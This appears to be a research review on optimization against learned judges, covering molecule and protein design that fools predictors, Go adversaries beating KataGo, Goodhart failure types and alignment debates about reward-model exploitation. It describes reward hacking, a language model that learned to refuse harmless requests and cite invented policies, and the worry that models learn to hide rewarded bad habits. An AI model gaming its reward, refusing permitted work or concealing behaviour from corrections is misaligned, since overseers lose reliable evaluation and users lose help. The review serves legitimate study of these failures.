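A forest's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful input gradient. The three search methods that Renz and colleagues tried, including a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules, used only the score itself. The optimization score climbed, while both control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one forest and of the half of the data it was trained on. They recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

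Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned an assumption behind that conclusion, that the forests agree about ordinary molecules. If they don't, a gap between the scores isn't evidence against the search. To check this, they set aside a tenth of each dataset before training and added close chemical relatives of those molecules. In the EGFR data, the held-out molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2, even though no search had produced them. That dataset has only 40 active molecules, so each forest learned from about 18 of them.

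Some gap is also expected whenever candidates are selected by a single noisy score, as in the normal-error model of best-of-n. Selection favors candidates whose scores were raised by chance errors, and a second judge with different errors won't repeat them.

Langevin and colleagues then estimated how large a gap to expect between the optimization and control scores. For each optimization score that a search reached, they drew control scores from held-out molecules with a similar optimization score and calculated the range that should contain 95% of them. The control scores in the searches did not fall below this range. For example, a generated molecule with an optimization score of 0.55 and a data control score of 0.15 would have no worse a control score than ordinary molecules with the same optimization score. The method has little data at the highest optimization scores, which strong searches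 reach, because few held-out molecules score that high.

In two other tasks, they made the forests' predictions agree from the start. For a protein called ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For JAK2, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required every final branch to cover at least three training molecules instead of one. The same three search methods then produced no major gap.

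This supports the idea that disagreement between the judges caused much of the original gap. But Langevin and colleagues also changed where the searches began. Renz and colleagues had started from random molecules in a large public database, whereas the new searches started from the held-out molecules, which resemble the judges' training data. Either change could have closed the gap. Telling their effects apart would take two more experiments, one with agreeing forests and a distant start, and one with disagreeing forests and a nearby start.

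A laboratory could learn more by making pairs of molecules with equal optimization scores, one from a search and one ordinary, and measuring both. If searches find flaws in the judge that ordinary molecules don't reveal, the generated molecules should be active less often. If the judge is unreliable at high scores in general, both groups should do equally badly. The second result would show that the search algorithm isn't the cause, but a chemist would still have a list of high-scoring molecules that don't work.

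The molecules weren't necessarily good when the judges agreed, either. Even on the two adjusted tasks, the search based on a neural network produced strings of repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which are unlike any sensible drug. The input to every forest was a list of the small fragments in a molecule, so all of them could give a good score to a molecule that made no chemical sense as a whole.

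### Staying near known molecules

In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) limit how much a molecule may differ from each judge's training data. They use Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. A molecule gets zero reward if its similarity to the closest molecule in any judge's training data is below that judge's cutoff.

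The cutoffs are hard to choose when there are several judges, because strict cutoffs may leave no molecule that meets them all. The program therefore repeats the design process and adjusts the cutoffs between runs. For drugs against EGFR, the final cutoffs were 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability in the body and 0.43 for passage through membranes. Without cutoffs, all three predictions improved, but the molecules drifted away from the training data and stopped resembling known EGFR drugs. With cutoffs, the designs shared a core structure with those drugs and included an approved drug, although the researchers had removed such drugs from the training data. This is good evidence that the judges were reliable within the cutoffs, but the same cutoffs would exclude an equally good drug of an entirely new kind.

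*PairIT* (2026) reports a similar result for a generator that modifies a given starting molecule. When the generator wasn't penalized for dissimilarity, it collapsed onto "property model-fooling attractors" that had almost nothing in common with the starting molecules. Adding the penalty or rejecting molecules whose similarity to the starting molecule was below 0.2 prevented this, and predicted activity stayed high.

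The other option is to retrain the judge. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) had chemists confirm or reject the judge's predictions for selected high-scoring molecules, then retrained the judge on their answers, giving less weight to uncertain ones. The judge's predictions moved closer to the true values, as defined by a simulated "oracle", and the best molecules became more drug-like. Chemists answer much faster than a laboratory can, but their opinions, like the judge's predictions, are a substitute for measurement.

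### Designing proteins through a structure predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence and gives its prediction a confidence score. Designers can use it as a judge by searching for a sequence whose prediction gets a high confidence score, a method known as hallucination.

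Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used it to design proteins whose copies join into symmetric rings. Their program:

1. starts with a random sequence and gives AlphaFold2 several copies of it;
2. calculates a score from AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted ring;
3. mutates the sequence, usually keeping only changes that improve the score;
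4. repeats this, typically for a few hundred steps.

Wicky and colleagues picked 150 designs with high confidence and put their genes into bacteria. The median yield of soluble protein was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. Few of the proteins dissolved, and none of those passed both checks of whether they had formed the intended structure. The researchers suspected that the search had produced "adversarial sequences", similar to the images used to attack image classifiers, even though it did not use AlphaFold2's gradient.

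They then kept the predicted shapes, threw away the sequences, and used ProteinMPNN to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) describe ProteinMPNN in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. It is a network trained on known protein structures to propose amino acids that fit a given backbone shape. The team used AlphaFold2 only to check that the new sequences would fold as intended.

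| Result | AlphaFold2's sequences | ProteinMPNN's sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Median soluble yield (mg per litre) | 9 | 247 |
| Expressed at high levels | almost none | 71 |
| Size consistent with the intended ring | – | 50 |

Seven crystal structures differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. So the search had found shapes that real proteins can adopt, and the main problem was the sequences.

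ProteinMPNN avoided the problem because it didn't optimize its sequences for AlphaFold2's score. Selecting among 24 to 48 of its sequences is a mild form of best-of-n, whereas hundreds of rounds of mutation and selection can reach sequences that ProteinMPNN would practically never propose. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* makes the same distinction for small molecules, treating a flawed score as much less dangerous for ranking finished candidates than as the goal of a search.

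The failed sequences may not all be adversarial examples in the strict sense. AlphaFold2 predicts shape, and a protein that would fold correctly on its own might still clump together inside a bacterium. In that case, AlphaFold2's prediction could be correct, and the mistake would be designing for shape alone. But RoseTTAFold, a separately developed structure predictor, did not confidently predict a structure for most of the original sequences, though it did for almost all of the new ones. This suggests that many of the original scores were AlphaFold2's errors.

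Dauparas and colleagues also had to protect ProteinMPNN from misleading details, so they shifted the atoms in its training structures by random amounts of about 0.02 ångströms. This made the model worse at recovering the natural amino acids from exact crystal structures but better at recovering them from predicted ones. This is probably because the calculations used to determine a crystal structure leave faint traces of each amino acid in the atoms' positions, and the noise erases them. The traces are predictive but useless for design, much like the invisible features that image classifiers learn.

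Searching through a predictor sometimes works. According to *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, an earlier project that used a different predictor, trRosetta, got 62 soluble proteins with the expected structural content from 129 designs. But a new sequence can't rescue every shape. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, the search often reached coiled shapes built from flat strands within five generations, which at first looked like a good sign. These designs had high AlphaFold2 confidence but failed in the laboratory. The paper suggests that the shapes themselves were impossible, since AlphaFold2 can give confident but implausible structures for repetitive sequences.

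AlphaFold 3 has a related weakness. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered 200 proteins and found that its predicted structures stayed the same with up to 40% of the amino acids changed, even when the changes should have destabilized the protein. This insensitivity to large changes is the opposite of the oversensitivity to small ones that adversarial images exploit. It means a search could fill a design with destabilizing amino acids without lowering its score much.

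### Why BindCraft's designs work

BindCraft designs binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen partner. Its search follows the gradient, so it looks even more like an attack on a classifier than the search by Wicky and colleagues does. BindCraft backpropagates through AlphaFold2 to the input sequence, according to *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning*. Amino acids are discrete, like text tokens, but a program can treat each position as a blend of all 20 and choose one later.

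The developers recall in *Behind the Paper* that they didn't believe their first result, in which seven of nine designs bound a protein called PD-L1, until a second kind of measurement confirmed it. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that between 10% and 100% of designs bound, depending on which of the tested targets they were made for.

*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes several steps after the gradient search that may explain the difference from 2022. By default, a version of ProteinMPNN called SolubleMPNN rewrites the parts of the binder that don't touch the partner. The search uses a version of AlphaFold2 trained on protein complexes, but a version trained only on single proteins then has to predict the same binding position. Further filters remove designs with low confidence, too few contacts or poorly defined structure.

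The rewriting probably matters most for solubility, given how well it worked for the rings. It can't explain the binding by itself, because the amino acids at the point of contact still come from the gradient search. Those amino acids must often be right, so following AlphaFold2's gradient can produce real improvements as well as exploits.

Separate evidence supports filtering. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* found that checking designs with AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold raised the success rate nearly tenfold. However, those designs came from a method based on physical energy calculations, so nobody had optimized them against the predictors that checked them. The two versions of AlphaFold2 that BindCraft uses are closely related and may share errors. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* mentions the hypothesis that methods like BindCraft outperform other generators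 partly because they use the same predictor as goal and filter. If so, a high pass rate would mean little without laboratory tests. Measuring what each step contributes would require making and testing proteins with one step left out at a time.

BindCraft's success also has limits. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used the program unmodified to design peptides, which are shorter than the chains it was built to design. The program produced strong binders for the protein MDM2 and for one site on the protein WDR5. The peptides designed for the interface between PD-L1 and its natural partner showed no detectable binding, although PD-L1 was the target of BindCraft's first success.

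### Training the judge to mark down optimized designs

All these remedies leave the judge's training alone or feed it new labels. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change the training for cases where no new measurements are possible. During training, their program repeatedly takes known designs, follows the judge's gradient for 50 steps to raise their scores, and teaches the judge to score the results lower. If f(x) is the judge's score and y the measured value, the loss is

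½·average of (f(x) − y)² + α·(average f over optimized designs − average f over known designs)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second lowers the scores of optimized designs and raises those of known ones, which keeps the judge from scoring everything too low. If each score could be set independently, a known design would get y + α, which minimizes ½(f − y)² − αf. The program adjusts α to keep the average score of optimized designs from exceeding that of known designs by more than a fixed margin.

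The program starts each new design from the best known one and again takes 50 gradient steps, so it stays within the region where training has lowered the scores. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and under several assumptions, the judge doesn't on average overestimate the designs found this way, though it can still overrate individual ones. Bukharin and colleagues also train a reward model on its own failures, in their case through adversarial training, but they first look for signs that an output is bad, whereas the conservative method lowers the scores of all optimized designs, including the good ones.

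On a benchmark of seven design tasks, the method had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best, which followed the gradient of an ensemble's mean, and 0.750 for an ordinary judge. It was also the only method to beat the best known design on every task. Most of the advantage came from the tasks outside biology. On one that involved designing a four-legged robot, the ordinary judge led to a score of 0.293, well below the 0.565 of the best known design. The three biological tasks show hardly any benefit:

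| Task | Best known design | Ordinary judge | Ensemble mean | Conservative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| DNA that affects protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.699 |

The benchmark isn't well suited to detecting exploitation. Each method submitted 128 designs and the table counts only the best, so the other 127 could have merely fooled the judge without affecting the result. In the fluorescence and protein-production tasks, the "true" values also come from neural networks, which may make errors of their own. The DNA-binding task is more trustworthy because its sequences have only eight letters, and researchers have measured all 65,536 of them. On that task, the conservative judge did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

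## Must strong optimization against a learned judge fail?

Strong optimization against a learned judge doesn't have to fail. If a judge's score is never off by more than ε on any possible output, the output with the highest score is within 2ε of the best possible quality, because the judge can overrate that output by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. This bound holds however strong the optimization is. But training only makes a judge's errors small on average over ordinary outputs, so its errors on unusual outputs can still be huge. Researchers disagree about whether strong optimization will always find those errors, and about whether useful systems need to optimize that strongly.

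### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways a measure can fail according to what breaks its connection to the goal.

Regressional failure occurs because selecting high scores also selects the errors that raised them. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests using Bayes' rule to correct for the error, which means expecting an output with a high score to be less good than its score indicates. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance for all outputs, the correction lowers expectations without changing which output ranks first.

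Extremal failure occurs when optimization reaches a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. This may happen because the judge is too simple. Suppose an answer with L hundred words has a true quality of L − L²/20, and every answer in the training data has between 100 and 300 words. The straight line 0.2 + 0.8L fits those answers to within 0.05 points, but at 2,000 words it predicts 16.2 when the true quality is zero. The failure may also happen because the world works differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

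In causal failure, someone acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal. Gao and colleagues imagine that informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to reward length. Padding an answer then raises its score without making it more informative. Adversarial failure involves another agent with goals of its own. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

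Fooling a learned judge is mainly a case of extremal failure, because the generator has reached outputs for which the judge's training data is a poor guide. The altered photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" are an example. They look ordinary, but a camera would almost never produce those exact pixels. Despite the name, an adversarial example doesn't require an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

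One of Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes closely resembles training on a reward model. In the "non-causal cobra effect", a regulator makes the metric part of an agent's goal, and the agent's search causes extremal failure or worsens regressional failure. They list this subtype under adversarial failure, so a trained generator's failure can belong to two categories at once.

The categories explain failures but don't predict when they will happen. Whether they happen depends partly on how common large errors are, as it does for best-of-n. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scores.

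### Are all learned judges exploitable?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that judges will probably remain exploitable as AI becomes more capable. The researchers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. One of the best defences for image classifiers at the time guaranteed 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet against very small changes to the images, while the best undefended classifier reached 91.0% on unaltered photographs. When the changes were three times as large, but still invisible to people, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 54.6%.

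Such weaknesses matter most when one model trains another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of several training methods by whether the main model can exploit its "helper" and whether it gains by doing so. Reinforcement learning on a reward model gets a high risk rating, because fooling the reward model directly increases the training reward. Imitating human demonstrations gets a low-to-medium rating because it offers little to exploit, but it also limits the model to roughly human performance. A tool that only checks the finished model is fairly safe too, unless engineers keep adjusting the training until the model passes. The paper describes these ratings as subjective.

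The board game Go is a severe test of whether judges become hard to fool once they are good enough at their task. Programs play Go far better than any person, and they have trained against opponents from the start.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. An untrained adversary would have lost nearly every game, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

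The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

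Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot rather than by being the better Go player. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the older design was causing the blind spot. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

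| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 search steps per move |
|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did help. After nine rounds, the program usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A separate adversary, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took little computation. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the trick can counter all of these in much the same way, whereas the programs' defences against one variation didn't carry over to the next.

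These experiments show that excellent average performance doesn't make a network hard to exploit. They are less direct evidence about learned judges, because the adversary's reward came from the rules of Go and not from KataGo's evaluation of the position. A generator trained on a judge's scores has an easier task in one respect, since it is rewarded directly when the judge scores an output too highly.

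### Does a judge have to be right everywhere?

A reader who commented on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that strong optimization against a learned judge doesn't have to fail. If people keep labelling the generator's latest outputs, the reward model only has to be mostly right about those. An easily fooled reward model would then need more labels, but the reader thought that larger models needed fewer. The reader also doubted that fooling a reward model would be dangerous, since it should normally just make the product worse, and companies have a strong incentive to fix that.

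One of the essay's researchers accepted much of this but questioned how many labels the judge would need. If people must correct the judge on nearly every adversarial example separately, they might as well score the generator's outputs themselves. Training a model to do something no person can do may also take far more optimization than bringing out an ability it already has, leaving too little time to collect fresh labels. The researcher was most concerned that rewarding the wrong behaviour for a time could give the model lasting habits, which later corrections might only teach it to hide.

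The researcher suggested returning the generator to an earlier checkpoint after each round of labels and retraining it with the corrected judge. In later experiments on repeated RLHF by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, restarting from the original weights worked much better than continuing from the previous round, which supports a similar approach. But the experiments used small models and no human raters, so they don't show how many human labels a much more capable system would need.

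The reader also suggested that direct preference optimization would avoid the problem because it has no separate reward model. The researcher suspected that the problem would remain in implicit form. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in quality with this method.

### Should an agent aim for a high evaluation at all?

Some alignment researchers object to the whole design, however good the judge is. If an agent's aim is to find the plan that an evaluator rates highest, they argue, then a plan that fools the evaluator into giving it the top rating achieves that aim. An agent rated on making diamonds, for example, would be aiming for high ratings rather than for diamonds. In their view, the agent and the evaluator would still be working against each other if the evaluator were smarter.

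A thought experiment compares a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard with a child who wants to work hard. The first benefits from any trick that would impress her. The second may misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool himself. On this view, engineers should try to produce agents like the second child. They can still use scores during training, because rewards shape a model's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal.

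Critics reply that the second child also chooses the plan that looks best to him. If he considers enough plans, some will look good only because he has misunderstood the world. He might, for instance, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Defenders of the argument accept that he can make such mistakes, but say that he isn't searching for them and would want to avoid them. Critics also object that an agent facing a new problem, with no examples to copy and no chance to practise, has to rely on some learned evaluation of its plans.

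The distinction between the children is sound, but it doesn't by itself prevent exploitation. The language model that learned to refuse harmless requests and cite invented policies didn't need to want a high score, because training found and reinforced whatever the judge accepted. An agent that cares about the right thing would still have to be produced by training, and the case for such agents rests on thought experiments and informal models of how minds work. Testing that case would require training both kinds of agent on the same task and comparing how often each chooses plans that its evaluation overrates.

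### Why do generators draw such good faces?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more hopeful, and compares learning human values to learning faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace notes that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But image generators learn from many examples, and nearly all the faces they produce look normal. If AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors might be small enough to tolerate.

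Critics answered that a face generator draws typical examples from a distribution it has learned, while a system meant to outperform people has no examples of such performance to imitate. The obvious way to exceed human performance is to search for whatever a learned judge rates highest. When people do this with a face classifier, the image it rates most face-like isn't a face.

Sampling and maximizing require different things from a model. For sampling, it is enough that errors are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the real photographs in a collection are too blurred to show a face, and the probability the generator gives to any set of images is within 0.2 percentage points of the real one. Then at most 0.3% of its samples fail to show a face. But a search for the highest score is safe only if the judge is right about the images the search reaches, however rare they are. If a judge gave the green goo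 the highest score, an unlimited search would return it every time.

Most practical methods lie in between. Participants in the debate pointed out that guided diffusion combines a judge with a model of realistic images, and makes good pictures. The critics replied that the image model helps by keeping the results typical, which works for faces because the training data is full of them. One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to make good faces, however strongly a classifier guided it. This would be useful to test, because faces would be outside the training data and anyone could check the results.

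The protein rings described earlier are close to a test of sampling against maximizing, and the sampled sequences did far better than the optimized ones. But the shapes came from a search that maximized a learned score, so maximizing contributed something that sampling sequences alone could not.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Much depends on whether judges improve faster than the optimizers that exploit them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposes measuring whether a model's resistance to attack grows as fast as its ordinary abilities when its size and training increase. If resistance grows more slowly, the gap will widen. The evidence is mixed. Larger reward models withstood more optimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but some larger language models were easier to fool with empty answers than smaller ones. In the nine rounds of Go training,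 finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues see this as a bottleneck for the defender, who needs many varied attacks to learn from, while an attacker needs only one that works.

The essay suggests that learned judges might eventually withstand strong optimization, much as ciphers became harder to break. For decades people broke one cipher after another, including a standard introduced in 1975 and broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has held up so far. Nobody has yet found a comparably robust design for a learned judge.

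To exploit a judge's errors, a generator must also be able to reach them from the outputs it normally produces. Best-of-n will practically never find some of the text that a gradient search finds, and a language model can't learn a trick that it never tries. But the starting point is a weak guide to what training can reach. The Go adversary began as a random network with almost no chance against KataGo, and learned to beat it by training against a series of weaker opponents first. Tests of a judge should therefore include long training runs with gradually harder tasks, as well as attacks that start from ordinary outputs.

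Finally, strong results may not require strong maximization. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of simple rules, which reliably tidies the house without looking for strange new ways to do it. If harder optimization causes harmful side effects, buyers should prefer systems that stop short of it. Critics reply that a goal nobody has achieved almost certainly requires an unfamiliar method, and that buyers can't avoid side effects they don't notice. Both arguments may be right about different tasks. There are plenty of good examples to imitate when tidying a house, but none when designing a binder for a protein that nothing is known to bind. For tasks without examples, a laboratory could compare designs sampled from a generator with designs from a hard search to see whether the search finds anything that sampling misses.
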